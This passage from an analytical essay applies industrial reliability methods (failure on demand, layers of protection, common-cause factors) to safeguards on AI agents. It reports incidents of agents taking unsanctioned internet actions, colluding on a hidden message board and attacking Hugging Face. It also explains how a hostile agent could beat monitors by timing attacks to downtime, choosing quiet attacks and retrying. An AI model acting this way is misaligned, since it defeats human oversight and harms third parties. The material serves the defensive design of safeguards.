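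### A check with one weak spot

Suppose a check on an AI agent's actions faces a demand each time the agent attempts a dangerous action. Most demands are of common kinds, and the check misses 0.1% of those. One rare kind makes up 0.1% of demands, and the check misses 90% of that kind.

The common kinds contribute 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999 to the PFD, and the rare kind contributes 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. The total is about 0.0019, which is inside the SIL 2 band. The largest f(x) is 0.9, so the safety score is 0.1.

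In a million dangerous actions, the check would miss about 1,900, and nearly half of those misses would come from the thousand actions of the rare kind. We should expect about that many misses if the agent only ever goes wrong by accident. But a hostile agent that has found the weak spot can use the rare kind every time, and the check would then stop only one attempt in ten.

The PFD rises as the rare kind of demand becomes more common. It is about 0.01 when the rare kind makes up 1% of demands, about 0.09 at 10%, and 0.9 when every demand is of that kind. The safety score is 0.1 in all three cases.

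The developer can afford one improvement. The first option in the table below removes all the misses on common kinds. The second fixes most of the weak spot but makes the check somewhat worse at everything else.

| Version of the check | Misses, common kinds | Misses, rare kind | PFD | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 90% | 0.0019 | 0.1 |
| Perfect on common kinds | 0% | 90% | 0.0009 | 0.1 |
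| Better on the rare kind | 0.5% | 10% | 0.0051 | 0.9 |

The second version has the best PFD and the third has the worst. The third has by far the best safety score, and the other two are tied. Each metric leaves out something the other measures, so a developer who sees only one could easily choose the wrong improvement.

Repairs also affect the two numbers differently. Littlewood and colleagues point out that removing a fault from a program lowers its PFD by the probability of the demands that trigger the fault. Every repair therefore helps a little, and fixing the faults triggered most often helps most. The safety score rises only when the developer fixes the worst weakness, and the next worst weakness limits how far it rises. In the example with five demands, making every program work on the fourth would cut the PFD by more than half, from 0.0058 to about 0.0027. The safety score would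 rise only from 0.3 to 0.4, because the attacker would switch to the third demand.

A check may also catch some varieties within a kind more often than others. Suppose the rare kind consists of ten equally common varieties. The check might miss each variety 90% of the time, or it might always miss nine of them and always catch the tenth. The PFD is the same in both cases. But if an attacker can tell the varieties apart, the safety score is 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

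In general, splitting a kind of demand into narrower kinds leaves the PFD unchanged, while the largest f(x) stays the same or goes up. An evaluation that sorts attacks into a few broad categories and reports the worst category's average can therefore make the safeguards look better than they are. The categories should be as fine as the distinctions the attacker could make.

### When the two numbers agree

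If f(x) is the same for every kind of demand, the average and the maximum are equal, and the demand profile doesn't matter.

Simple equipment can come close to this. A broken high-level switch will fail to stop the flow whether the fuel is rising because staff chose the wrong tank or because the ship pumped too much, so an engineer can give the switch one PFD and use it for both causes.

The tank alarm is different because it gets credit after a wrong-tank error but none when the gauge sticks. A LOPA worksheet therefore contains a rough version of f(x), with one value for each initiating event, and an analyst could read the worst value from it. Analysts usually don't need that value, since the rest of the calculation depends on how often each event happens.

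For software, Eckhardt and Lee think a constant θ(x) is probably too much to expect in most applications, and Littlewood and colleagues agree that some variation in difficulty is almost certain. The size of that variation in practice is harder to say, but there is at least one measurement. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) uses data from about 3,000 first versions of a program for a fairly simple mathematical problem. About 10% failed on the easiest input and about 23% on the hardest.

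| Case | Average failure probability | Worst failure probability | Worst divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs assumed by Eckhardt and Lee | 0.0002 | 0.1 | About 500 |
| Five demands from Littlewood and colleagues | 0.0058 | 0.7 | About 120 |
| Check with one weak spot | 0.0019 | 0.9 | About 470 |
| 3,000 programs used by Bishop and Strigini | 0.10 to 0.23, depending on the profile | 0.23 | 1 to 2.25 |

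Only the last row comes from real programs, and it has by far the smallest gap. That gap is a poor guide to checks on AI agents, because the programs were first attempts, many of which failed even on easy inputs. A developer who improves a check by fixing the failures that turn up in use will mostly fix common ones. This lowers the average but may not lower the maximum, so the gap could well grow as the check improves.

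### The worst case as an upper bound

The largest f(x) is an upper bound on the PFD, whatever the demand profile. Call it m. Every f(x) is at most m, so the weighted average satisfies

PFD = sum of p(x) × f(x) ≤ sum of p(x) × m = m

The last step holds because the shares add up to 1. By the same argument, the PFD can't be lower than the smallest f(x).

Bishop and Strigini use this to see how much an unknown profile could matter. They consider an extreme profile that contains only the hardest and easiest demands. As the weight moves from the easiest to the hardest, the PFD rises from the smallest f(x) to the largest, and no other profile can put it outside that range. A PFD measured at one site may therefore be wrong for another site that uses the same software, but the worst case holds at both.

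This is useful for AI safeguards because a developer can't know what every customer will do. If the true safety score is 0.97 per demand, the safeguards fail on at most 3% of demands from any customer whose demands are all on the list, whether an accident or an attacker causes those demands.

The bound may be very loose. For the check with one weak spot, it guarantees only that the PFD is at most 0.9, while the actual PFD is 0.0019. Someone who had only the safety score would have no reason to think the check was any good at stopping accidents.

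The inequality also depends on the list of demands being complete. Anthropic's coding-agent check missed a larger share of the agent's real oversteps than of the synthetic attacks. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the attacks didn't include the agent's ordinary mistakes. If a hostile model could imitate those mistakes, they belong on the list of possible attacks. Testers can make the bound more trustworthy by adding known accidents to the red team's attacks and using the worst result from the combined list.

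The inequality also makes every measured miss rate a lower bound on the worst case, because any average over part of the list is at most m. If the 17% miss rate for real oversteps is right, and if overreach of that kind could cause a catastrophe, then the classifier on its own has a true safety score of at most 0.83, and no red teaming is needed to establish this.

Bishop and Strigini suggest a way for a software developer to put a ceiling on m without finding the worst demand. The share of programs that fail on any particular demand can't be larger than the share with any fault at all. If 5% of the programs a team might write are faulty, at most 5% of them fail on the worst demand. But they say that methods for estimating this share are immature. The approach also wouldn't help with a classifier that is already known to miss things, because its probability of having a fault is 1, which makes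 the ceiling 1 too.

### Whether the worst case describes anything real

One objection to safety scores is that they describe a situation nobody expects to be in. The check with one weak spot will probably stop more than 99.8% of the dangerous actions it meets, so a report that it fails 90% of the time would badly mislead its owner. The AI may not be hostile, and even if it is, it may not know about the weak spot or may never have a chance to use it. A score calculated for the worst case on all of these points is not a forecast of what will happen.

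The safety score uses the largest f(x) over all attacks, so it is a mistake to read it as a forecast. A forecast would replace the largest f(x) with an average over attacks, which requires the probability that a hostile AI chooses each one. The developer doesn't have those probabilities.

*On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (Rass, 2015), written for a European project on the security of utility networks, compares Bayesian and minimax decision making. A Bayesian decision maker starts with a hypothesis, updates it on the evidence, and prepares for what is then likely, while a minimax decision maker prepares for the worst that could happen without forming a hypothesis. Rass chooses minimax because the defender's idea of an attacker's motives can be arbitrarily wrong. He calls it more pessimistic, but better suited to cases where data are missing, inaccurate or untrustworthy.

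Data on an AI model's intentions may well be untrustworthy. Anthropic's sketches assume a model so capable that its developer can't rule out that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. A thousand tests without an attack would then be weak evidence about what the model would do in use, and so about p(x) for a hostile AI. The red team could still measure f(x) by carrying out the attacks itself.

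Worst cases are also useful when there is no opponent. Bishop and Strigini consider software that nobody is attacking, and they use an extreme profile containing only the hardest and easiest demands because engineers can't normally work out the difficulty of every demand in a real project. No plant would ever meet this profile, but it still gives a valid limit.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability applies to deliberate attacks. Attackers may know what they are going to do, but the system's owner doesn't, so the next successful attack is uncertain to the owner. Littlewood and Strigini compare this to software failures, which people used to say were not random because the same input always produces the same failure. Engineers still give software a probability of failure because nobody knows which inputs will come next. A one-off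 event has no long-run frequency to measure, so its probability has to express how strongly somebody believes it will happen.

They admit that some attackers are much easier to predict than others. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, but for a single attack by a hostile government, extrapolating from statistics is "close to impossible". Millions of copies of a hostile AI may be running, but they share the same training, so if one would choose a particular attack, the others might too. That makes them more like one government than a crowd of vandals, and forecasting their behaviour would be mostly guesswork.

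The reply holds, but the safety score still depends on assumptions. Minimax, as Rass describes it, protects only against the actions that the defender has identified. The tester therefore has to know what the AI could do, even though there is no longer any need to guess what it wants. That is an improvement, because a red team can test an AI's abilities directly, but it is still a demanding requirement.

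Minimax also has a drawback, because it ignores all available data by design. The version of the check that never misses a common kind of dangerous action gets no higher a safety score for that, even if nobody has ever seen any other kind. A developer who trusted only the safety score would prefer the third version, even though it misses five times as many ordinary dangerous actions as the original.

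Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the check faces a deliberate attack, and a rough estimate may be enough to decide. Suppose every miss does the same amount of harm and a hostile AI always uses the weak spot. Let h be the share of demands that are deliberate attacks. The original check fails with probability (1 − h) × 0.0019 + h × 0.9, and the third version with probability (1 − h) × 0.0051 + h × 0.1. The third version fails less often when h is above about 0.004, or one demand in 250.

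Littlewood and Strigini value probabilities for this kind of comparison, in which one design beats another over a wide range of assumptions. The third version is better whether attacks make up 2% of demands or 20%, so the developer doesn't need to know which. The original is better if attacks make up only one in 10,000. The two versions break even at one in 250, and a developer who can't say which side of that the real share is on has no basis for preferring either, because neither the PFD nor the safety score provides one.

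## Demand rate when the attacker chooses it

Which of two checks is better can depend on the share of demands that are deliberate attacks, but calculating an accident frequency also requires the number of demands per year. For the gasoline tank, that number comes from the shipping schedule and the staff's record of mistakes, and nobody at the depot is trying to increase it. A hostile agent can choose the number, timing and kind of demands it makes.

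Even when every demand is accidental, the demand rate affects how engineers measure a safeguard's reliability.

### Low demand, high demand and continuous duty

IEC 61508, the international standard behind the safety integrity levels (SILs), sorts safety functions into three modes. A low-demand function is needed at most once a year, a high-demand function is needed more often, and a continuous function works all the time. In Foord and colleagues' example of a car, air bags are a low-demand function, while steering and ordinary braking are in frequent or continuous use. Hauge and colleagues call railway signalling a typical high-demand system.

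According to *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), the standard uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for low-demand functions and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for high-demand and continuous functions. If a car's steering fails on the motorway, an accident follows almost at once, so the risk depends on how often the steering fails. A broken air bag does no harm until there is a crash, so the relevant measure is the probability that it is broken at that moment.

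The PFD table and the hourly table agree at the boundary of exactly one demand a year. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) treats a year as roughly 10,000 hours. A function with a PFD of 0.0001 that faces one demand a year fails to prevent an accident once in 10,000 years, or once in 100 million hours. That PFD is the upper limit for SIL 4 in the PFD table, and that hourly rate is the upper limit for SIL 4 in the hourly table.

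Nothing physical changes in a valve at that rate, and reliability researchers have complained about the boundary for years. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Reliability performance of safety instrumented systems*, call the division into low and high demand "not easy to justify". Liu (2014), in *Discrimination of low- and high-demand modes of safety-instrumented systems*, found few explanations for the line's position. A thesis, *Reliability assessment of safety instrumented systems operating in high demand mode*, describes a second criterion, which also counts a function as high-demand if demands come more than twice as often as tests. This criterion makes more physical sense because it concerns the important question of whether a test or a demand is likely to reveal a fault first.

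### Why the accident rate levels off

The tank's high-level switch breaks 0.02 times a year and is tested yearly, so its PFD is 0.01. With one demand every ten years, multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year. The same multiplication is wrong for 100 demands a year. It gives one accident a year, but the switch breaks only once in 50 years and stops every overfill while it works.

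The multiplication treats each of the 100 demands as a separate chance of failure. In practice, the first demand after a breakdown causes an overflow, and the owner then finds and repairs the broken switch.

To allow for this, let λ be the failure rate, T the time between tests, and δ the number of demands per year, arriving at random. If the switch breaks with time u left until the next test, the probability of at least one demand in that time is 1 − e^(−δu). Averaging this over all values of u from 0 to T and multiplying by λ gives the accident frequency H:

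H = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−δT)) / (δT)]

When demands are rare, the bracketed term is close to δT/2, so H is about δ × λT/2, which is the demand rate times the PFD. When demands are frequent, the bracketed term is close to 1 and H is about λ.

| Demands on the switch | Demand rate × PFD | Allowing for repair after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | One accident in 1,000 years | One in about 1,030 years |
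| One a year | One in 100 years | One in about 136 years |
| 10 a year | One in 10 years | One in about 56 years |
| 100 a year | One a year | One in about 51 years |

Foord and colleagues advise testing a function at least twice as often as demands occur, and preferably five times as often, to keep the accident rate well below the function's failure rate. By the formula above, the accident rate is about 21% of the failure rate when testing is twice as frequent as demands, and about 9% when it is five times as frequent.

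*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* warns that using a PFD for a high-demand function can lead to over-engineering. Suppose the tank's owner faces 100 demands a year and will accept one accident in 50 years. Dividing the accepted accident rate by the demand rate gives a required PFD of 0.0002, one-fiftieth of the existing switch's PFD, even though that switch already meets the target.

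Unlike a switch, which stops working when it fails, the classifier that checks a coding agent's actions keeps working but misses some dangerous actions. If it misses 1% of them at random and nobody notices, 100 dangerous actions a year lead to one miss a year on average, and 10,000 lead to 100. Multiplying the number of dangerous actions by the miss rate is therefore right for the classifier even at high demand rates, where the same calculation is wrong for the switch. The number of misses has no upper limit unless somebody finds each miss and fixes its cause, in which case misses can't keep coming faster than new weaknesses appear.

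Frequent demands can also help by revealing faults. Foord and colleagues describe a device that fails once in 50 years and protects against two hazards, one arising 25 times a year and the other once in ten years. Against the frequent hazard, the device qualifies only as SIL 1. But each of the frequent demands also tests the device, so a fault stays hidden for at most two weeks, or 0.04 years. Against the rare hazard, the PFD is therefore 0.04 ÷ (2 × 50) = 0.0004, which is SIL 3. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) includes this effect in a general formula for the average PFD.

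An AI agent's ordinary mistakes test its classifier in the same way, but they can reveal only some of its faults. If the classifier blocks something every day, its owner can tell that it is switched on but learns very little about whether it would catch a rare kind of action that a hostile agent might prefer.

### Choosing the moment

*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) describes the average PFD as a mean unavailability, the share of time the equipment could not act. An attacker who knows the test schedule can wait until the day before a test, when the single switch's probability of failure is 0.02, double its average of 0.01.

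Waiting helps the attacker more against redundant equipment. Suppose there are two such switches, either of which can stop the flow, and they break independently. At time t after a test, the probability that both are broken is about (λt)². This probability averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval and peaks at three times that, (λT)², just before the next test. With λT = 0.02, the average is 0.00013 and the peak is 0.0004.

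*Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) gives the general rule for N devices of which M must work. The peak is N − M + 2 times the average, so the ratio is 2 for a single device, 3 for this pair and 4 if any one of three devices is enough. If a common cause could disable both switches, the pair would behave partly like a single device, and the ratio would be between 2 and 3.

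The owner can halve the peak without buying anything by scheduling the two switches' yearly tests six months apart instead of on the same day. One switch then has a 0.01 probability of being broken when the other reaches 0.02, so the probability that both are broken never exceeds 0.0002. The average also falls, to about 0.00008.

A factor of two or three is within the error that engineers accept in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), so knowing the schedule helps an attacker much less than knowing whether the safeguard is working. Suppose a monitoring system is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and never misses anything when it is up. An accident has a 1% chance of happening while the monitor is down. An agent that can tell when the monitor is down can wait for one of those hours and succeed every time, so the same monitor is 100 times more likely to fail against the agent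 than against an accident.

The owner can remove the small advantage by making the schedule unpredictable. To remove the large one, the owner has to either keep the agent from finding out when the monitor is down or suspend the agent's work until the monitor is back.

### Trying again after a failure

A safety score of 0.99 per attempt leaves the agent a 0.01 chance of success each time. If nothing happens to the agent when it fails, it can try again. The safeguards have a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts, as in the earlier example of a whole deployment, and a 5% chance of stopping all of 300. An agent that can make an attempt every minute can make 100 in less than two hours.

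If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%, provided the attempts are independent. If the 1% is instead the chance that the safeguards have any weakness at all, and an agent would find it on the first attempt, 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Real cases are probably in between, since a classifier that blocked a command once will often block the same command again.

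An agent that varies its attempts can find a weak spot it didn't know about. If it doesn't know which seven attacks out of a hundred the check reliably misses, it can try different attacks in random order. Its chance of having hit at least one of the seven is 53% after ten tries and 100% after 94. Keeping the weak spot secret therefore protects the owner only as long as something limits the number of tries.

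OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes a similar point about a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. The model's persistence makes it useful on hard problems but also gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions. Earlier models stopped at an obstacle and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one gets past a safeguard, even if the model isn't hostile.

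### When detection ends the campaign

Now suppose the developer stops the agent for good after catching an attempt. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, or the developer catches it and ends the campaign with probability c, or neither happens and the agent can try again.

Let P be the probability that the agent eventually succeeds. It either succeeds now or, with probability 1 − s − c, is back where it started:

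P = s + (1 − s − c) × P

Solving for P gives

P = s / (s + c)

The agent's chance of eventual success does not depend on how many attempts it makes per year, provided the deployment lasts long enough for the campaign to finish. An agent that tries every hour has the same chance as one that tries every month.

| Chance of detection per attempt, c | Eventual success when s = 0.01 | Average number of attempts |
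|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 17 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50 |
| 0 | 100% | 100 |

All five rows have the same success chance per attempt, so an evaluation that scored single attempts would give each of them 0.99.

If the deployment ends early, the demand rate matters again. At c = 0.05, an agent with time for only ten attempts has an 8% chance of succeeding instead of 17%. A developer can therefore lower the risk by shortening the deployment or limiting the number of actions, but neither helps much if detection ends most campaigns after two or three attempts.

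When s is much smaller than c, P is close to s/c, so doubling the chance of detection (c) lowers P about as much as halving the chance of success (s). A PFD does not reflect this benefit of detection. A check that silently blocks a dangerous action has the same PFD as one that blocks it and alerts somebody, because both prevent the harm from that attempt. But the silent check protects much less against repeated attempts, because it leaves the agent free to continue.

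The strongest attack on a single attempt may not be the strongest over a whole campaign. Suppose a red team has found two attacks. The bold one succeeds 5% of the time and leads to detection 60% of the time. The quiet one succeeds 1% of the time and leads to detection 2% of the time. A tester who scores single attempts picks the bold attack and reports a safety score of 0.95. But if the agent can keep trying until it succeeds or is detected, the bold attack eventually succeeds 0.05 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 8% of the time, and the quiet one succeeds 0.01 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 33% of the time. The tester should then use the quiet attack and report a score of about 0.67.

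The calculation also assumes that detection ends the campaign. Closing one session does not end it if other copies of the same model keep attacking. If each copy has a 2% chance of success before the developer catches it, and the developer stops only that copy, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 50% after about 35 copies. Withdrawing the model entirely would keep that chance much closer to 2%, unless many copies were already attacking at the same time.

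Developers under pressure to continue their work may pause a model and then restart it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the dates of one pause at OpenAI. On 4 July 2026, a burst of activity by agents that OpenAI was testing caused an outage. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations while it investigated and dealt with a weakness the agents had used, and it approved a restart on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents were again communicating in ways OpenAI had not permitted, and on 11 July agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

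In the formula, c should therefore be the probability that the developer notices an attempt and responds in a way that prevents the next one. OpenAI came closer to this kind of response with its long-running model. It paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all of the remaining misses to be minor and then restored limited access. Following a whole session should raise c most for attempts spread over many steps, each of which looks acceptable on its own.

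### A clean record when the agent can wait

If a plant has had no overfills in many years, its operators have good reason to estimate a low demand rate. Suppose a fault occurs at random about once in 100 days. The probability of seeing none in 1,000 days is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, so a clean record of that length practically rules out a fault that frequent.

The same record may provide no evidence about an agent that can wait. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent is hostile and plans to do nothing until it has access to something valuable, which it will not get for at least 1,000 days. The record will be clean for those 1,000 days whether or not the agent is hostile, so Bayes's rule leaves the probability at 1%. People who study deliberate attacks disagree about whether anyone can estimate that probability in the first place.

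A clean record is some evidence that an agent isn't hostile, because it is difficult for a hostile agent to wait without giving itself away. If a hostile agent had a 50% chance of giving itself away in the first 1,000 days, a clean record over that period would lower the probability of hostility from 1% to about 0.5%. That is a small reduction for almost three years of observation, and nowhere near enough to justify treating attacks as rare events with a known rate.

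OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to the long-running model. This is decent evidence about overreach, because the model had overreached before under similar conditions. But OpenAI should expect the same result from a model that wanted to earn more access before circumventing the safeguards.

A quiet record can also result from deterrence. Let G be what the agent would gain from success and L what it would lose by being caught, both measured by its own values. If the agent compares only expected gains and losses, an attempt is worthwhile when s × G is greater than c × L. With s = 0.01 and c = 0.5, G must be more than 50 times L. If c falls to 0.05, G only has to be more than five times L, so some agents that had been deterred would start to attack.

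In a LOPA, the demand rate and the PFD are separate inputs. For example, a better shut-off valve doesn't change how often the level gauge sticks and creates a demand. If an agent can be deterred, however, the safeguards affect the demand rate, so a rate measured with monitoring on is valid only while monitoring stays on. An owner who sees no attacks and removes the monitoring as unnecessary may cause the first attack.

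Deterrence may also fail without warning. An agent that expects its developer to replace it next month has little to lose by being caught, so L is small and an attempt may be worthwhile even when detection is likely. A deterred agent could also make no attempts for two years and then a thousand in one afternoon, which would move its safeguards from the low-demand mode to the high-demand mode that day.

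### Ten runs in 122

For some recent incidents, the total number of runs is known, so a rate can be calculated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, published an *Incident Report* (2026) covering 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

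Ten in 122 runs is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. At 8% per run, 12 runs a year would produce about one such event a year, which is the limit of the low-demand mode. A developer that ran 1,000 a year would expect about 80 events, or between 40 and 150 given the interval.

That calculation is valid only for runs like AISI's. The institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous cyber activity.

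A LOPA starts from how often trouble occurs before any protection layer acts. AISI's count with the classifiers off is therefore the right one to use, as long as the agent doesn't behave differently when it knows they are on. If AISI had counted only the events that got past a classifier, an analyst who then multiplied by the classifier's PFD would count the classifier's protection twice.

The tasks are a bigger problem because, in a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make this behaviour more likely, although it also occurred in some runs where the agent had what it needed. A company whose agents rarely face impossible tasks should expect a lower rate, but these 122 runs can't be used to calculate how much lower. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other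 contexts.

The 8% also depends on the mix of models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If AISI had run only Mythos 5, the headline figure might have been about 21%. The figure may also go out of date with the next model. AISI (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

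AISI catalogued 19 separate actions in those ten runs, but warns that they were not 19 incidents, since most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used things an earlier one had left behind. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than 4% to 15%.

After four incidents in which Claude reached the real internet during tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is about one in 2.3 million, compared with one in 12 for AISI. The figures are compatible because Anthropic was looking only for cases as severe as the four it knew about, and its review covered far more than one difficult challenge. An analyst could get almost any demand rate by choosing the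 denominator.

AISI's figure gives a rough initiating-event rate of perhaps one run in ten for agents doing hard cybersecurity tasks with open internet access. It measures how often agents overreached while trying to finish their assigned task. It can't be used as the rate at which a hostile AI would attack, because a hostile AI might have finished the task quietly and waited.

There is less evidence from outside of testing. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that on 9 October 2026 Anthropic described further unintended actions by Claude, several of them during regular use. Zero is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary deployments, but the rate can't be calculated without the number of sessions that had no unintended actions.

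### Seven hundred agents and one discovery

METR estimates that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The counts are approximate partly because METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts.

Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%, but METR's other figures give different percentages. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents altogether, so the share that took part would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 and 1.4% if there were 50,000. The share of all agents launched is closest to a demand rate per run, since an agent had to find the board before it could join anything there. But that share also depends on the tasks OpenAI had set, many of which were impossible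 to complete as intended.

The 700 decisions had a common cause, so the attack is closer to one demand with 700 participants than to 700 independent demands. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, the rest were copies of a second, and they were reading the same messages. Participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way in and shared it. If that agent had found nothing, most of the others might never have taken part.

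Suppose a safeguard with a PFD of 0.01 had faced the 700 attempts. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives an expected 7 failures, whether or not the attempts were independent. If they were independent, the probability of at least one failure would be 99.9%. If they were so alike that the safeguard would stop either all of them or none, that probability would be 1%. The expected number of failures therefore doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is when a single failure is enough to cause one.

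## Multiplying layers when failures are shared

LOPA multiplies the layers' PFDs, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. A common cause can make safeguards fail together, as one did when it made 700 agents attack together.

For two layers, A and B, it is always true that

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

LOPA uses B's ordinary PFD for the last term. If whatever broke A also tends to break B, the last term should be larger, so LOPA underestimates the accident frequency.

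Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe in Houston with electric heating to keep it from freezing. The power fails about once a year, and freezing weather lasts about a week a year, or 2% of the time. Multiplying the two suggests the pipe would freeze once every 50 years. But freezing weather also causes some power failures. If it caused half of them, the pipe would freeze every other year, 25 times as often.

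Bridges and colleagues call independence LOPA's most important rule. If the layers are not independent, the analyst can't use LOPA and needs an event tree or a fault tree. An event tree starts at the initiating event and branches at each layer, so a layer can have one failure probability if the previous layer worked and another if it failed. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and it treats a part shared by two layers as a single part.

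### A part that serves two layers

One of LOPA's originators has seen companies count a single automatic shut-off as two layers to get a lower PFD. The shut-off has two sensors, one logic unit and two valves. Either sensor can trigger it, and either valve can stop the flow. The companies count each pair of one sensor and one valve as a complete shut-off with its own logic unit, although both pairs share the same one.

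Suppose each sensor and each valve has a PFD of 0.005 and the shared logic unit has a PFD of 0.001. Each supposed layer then has a PFD of about 0.011, and multiplying the two gives about 0.00012. But the logic unit disables both layers when it fails, which has a probability of 0.001. Adding the probability that both sensors fail, 0.000025, and the same probability for both valves gives a total of about 0.00105, nearly nine times the multiplied figure. This total still leaves out anything that could disable both sensors at once, such as a technician miscalibrating them in the same way.

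### The beta factor

A shared logic unit is visible on a drawing, but a careless technician isn't. Engineers allow for shared causes they can't list by using a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a layer's failures that also disable the other layer. If both layers have a PFD of p, then

P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β) × p]² + β × p

The squared term is the chance that two separate failures coincide, and β × p is the chance of a shared failure.

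If two layers each have a 0.01 probability of failure on demand and fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01² = 0.0001. If they share 10% of their failures, the shared failures contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and independent failures that happen to coincide contribute 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, or 11 times the probability for independent layers.

| Share of failures in common, β | Probability that both layers fail | Compared with multiplying |
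|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | The same |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 50 times |
| 100% | 0.01 | 100 times |

Multiplying the layers' PFDs underestimates the combined PFD by a larger factor as the layers improve. For two layers with a PFD of 0.001 each, multiplying gives one in a million, but if they share 10% of their failures, the combined PFD is about one in 10,000.

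Adding layers doesn't help much either. If the same 10% of failures disables all three layers, adding a third layer at 0.01 lowers the joint failure probability only from 0.0011 to 0.0010, whereas it would cut it by a factor of 100 if the layers failed independently. Halving the shared fraction to 5% would lower the probability for two layers to 0.0006, so the owner would do better to make the existing layers less alike than to add a third.

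The last row of the table is the worst possible case. The two layers can't fail together more often than the better one fails, so the probability that both fail is at most the smaller of the two PFDs. In the worked LOPA for the tank, the operator had a PFD of 0.1 and the automatic shut-off had a PFD of 0.01. If the operator failed every time the shut-off did, the tank would overflow once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000. An analyst who knows nothing about what the layers share can still use this limit by giving credit only to the better layer.

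Joint failure can also be less likely than the product of the layers' individual failure probabilities if each layer is strong where the other is weak. This can happen in Littlewood and Miller's model of programs written by different methods.

### What AI safeguards have in common

Suppose two AI classifiers check a coding agent's actions and a team of people reviews whatever they flag. These safeguards could share failures in several ways.

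If two classifiers come from the same base model, an action that fools one will often fool the other. Using different base models helps, but *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that some correlation remains, because leading language models share much of their training data and every layer examines the same plan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example from India, where two classifiers that can't read Telugu in Latin letters will both miss the same text. A developer therefore can't multiply miss rates measured in English and apply the result to that text.

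The classifiers may also run on the same servers, so that one outage stops both. Bridges and colleagues count two functions on one plant control system as separate layers only if they share nothing except the backplane, the board that connects the cards. Each function needs its own sensors, input card, processor, output card and valve. By the same rule, two classifiers that depend on the same servers and the same record of the agent's actions would not count as separate layers.

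The reviewers are a shared resource too. Under LOPA, an analyst can count a work group only once per scenario, so if both classifiers send their alerts to the same team, the analyst can take only one credit for that team.

The most serious overlap may be between a classifier and the agent it checks. If both come from the same base model, the flaw that makes the agent hostile might also make the classifier lenient. The classifier would then share a cause with the initiating event. The tank's alarm got no credit for the same reason when its gauge stuck. A strict analyst would give the classifier no credit against a hostile agent, but might still give it some against other initiating events.

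### Shared failure modes among alignment methods

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for making a model safe through training and design. They start with ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together with probability 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, and 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated. By the beta-factor calculation, even a little sharing removes most of the benefit. If 10% of each method's failures disable all the others, the probability that all ten fail is 0.01, which is 100 million times the probability for independent failures.

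Dung and Mai then compare seven real or proposed methods against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a method might well fail to make the model safe. In one, the model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. In another, judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

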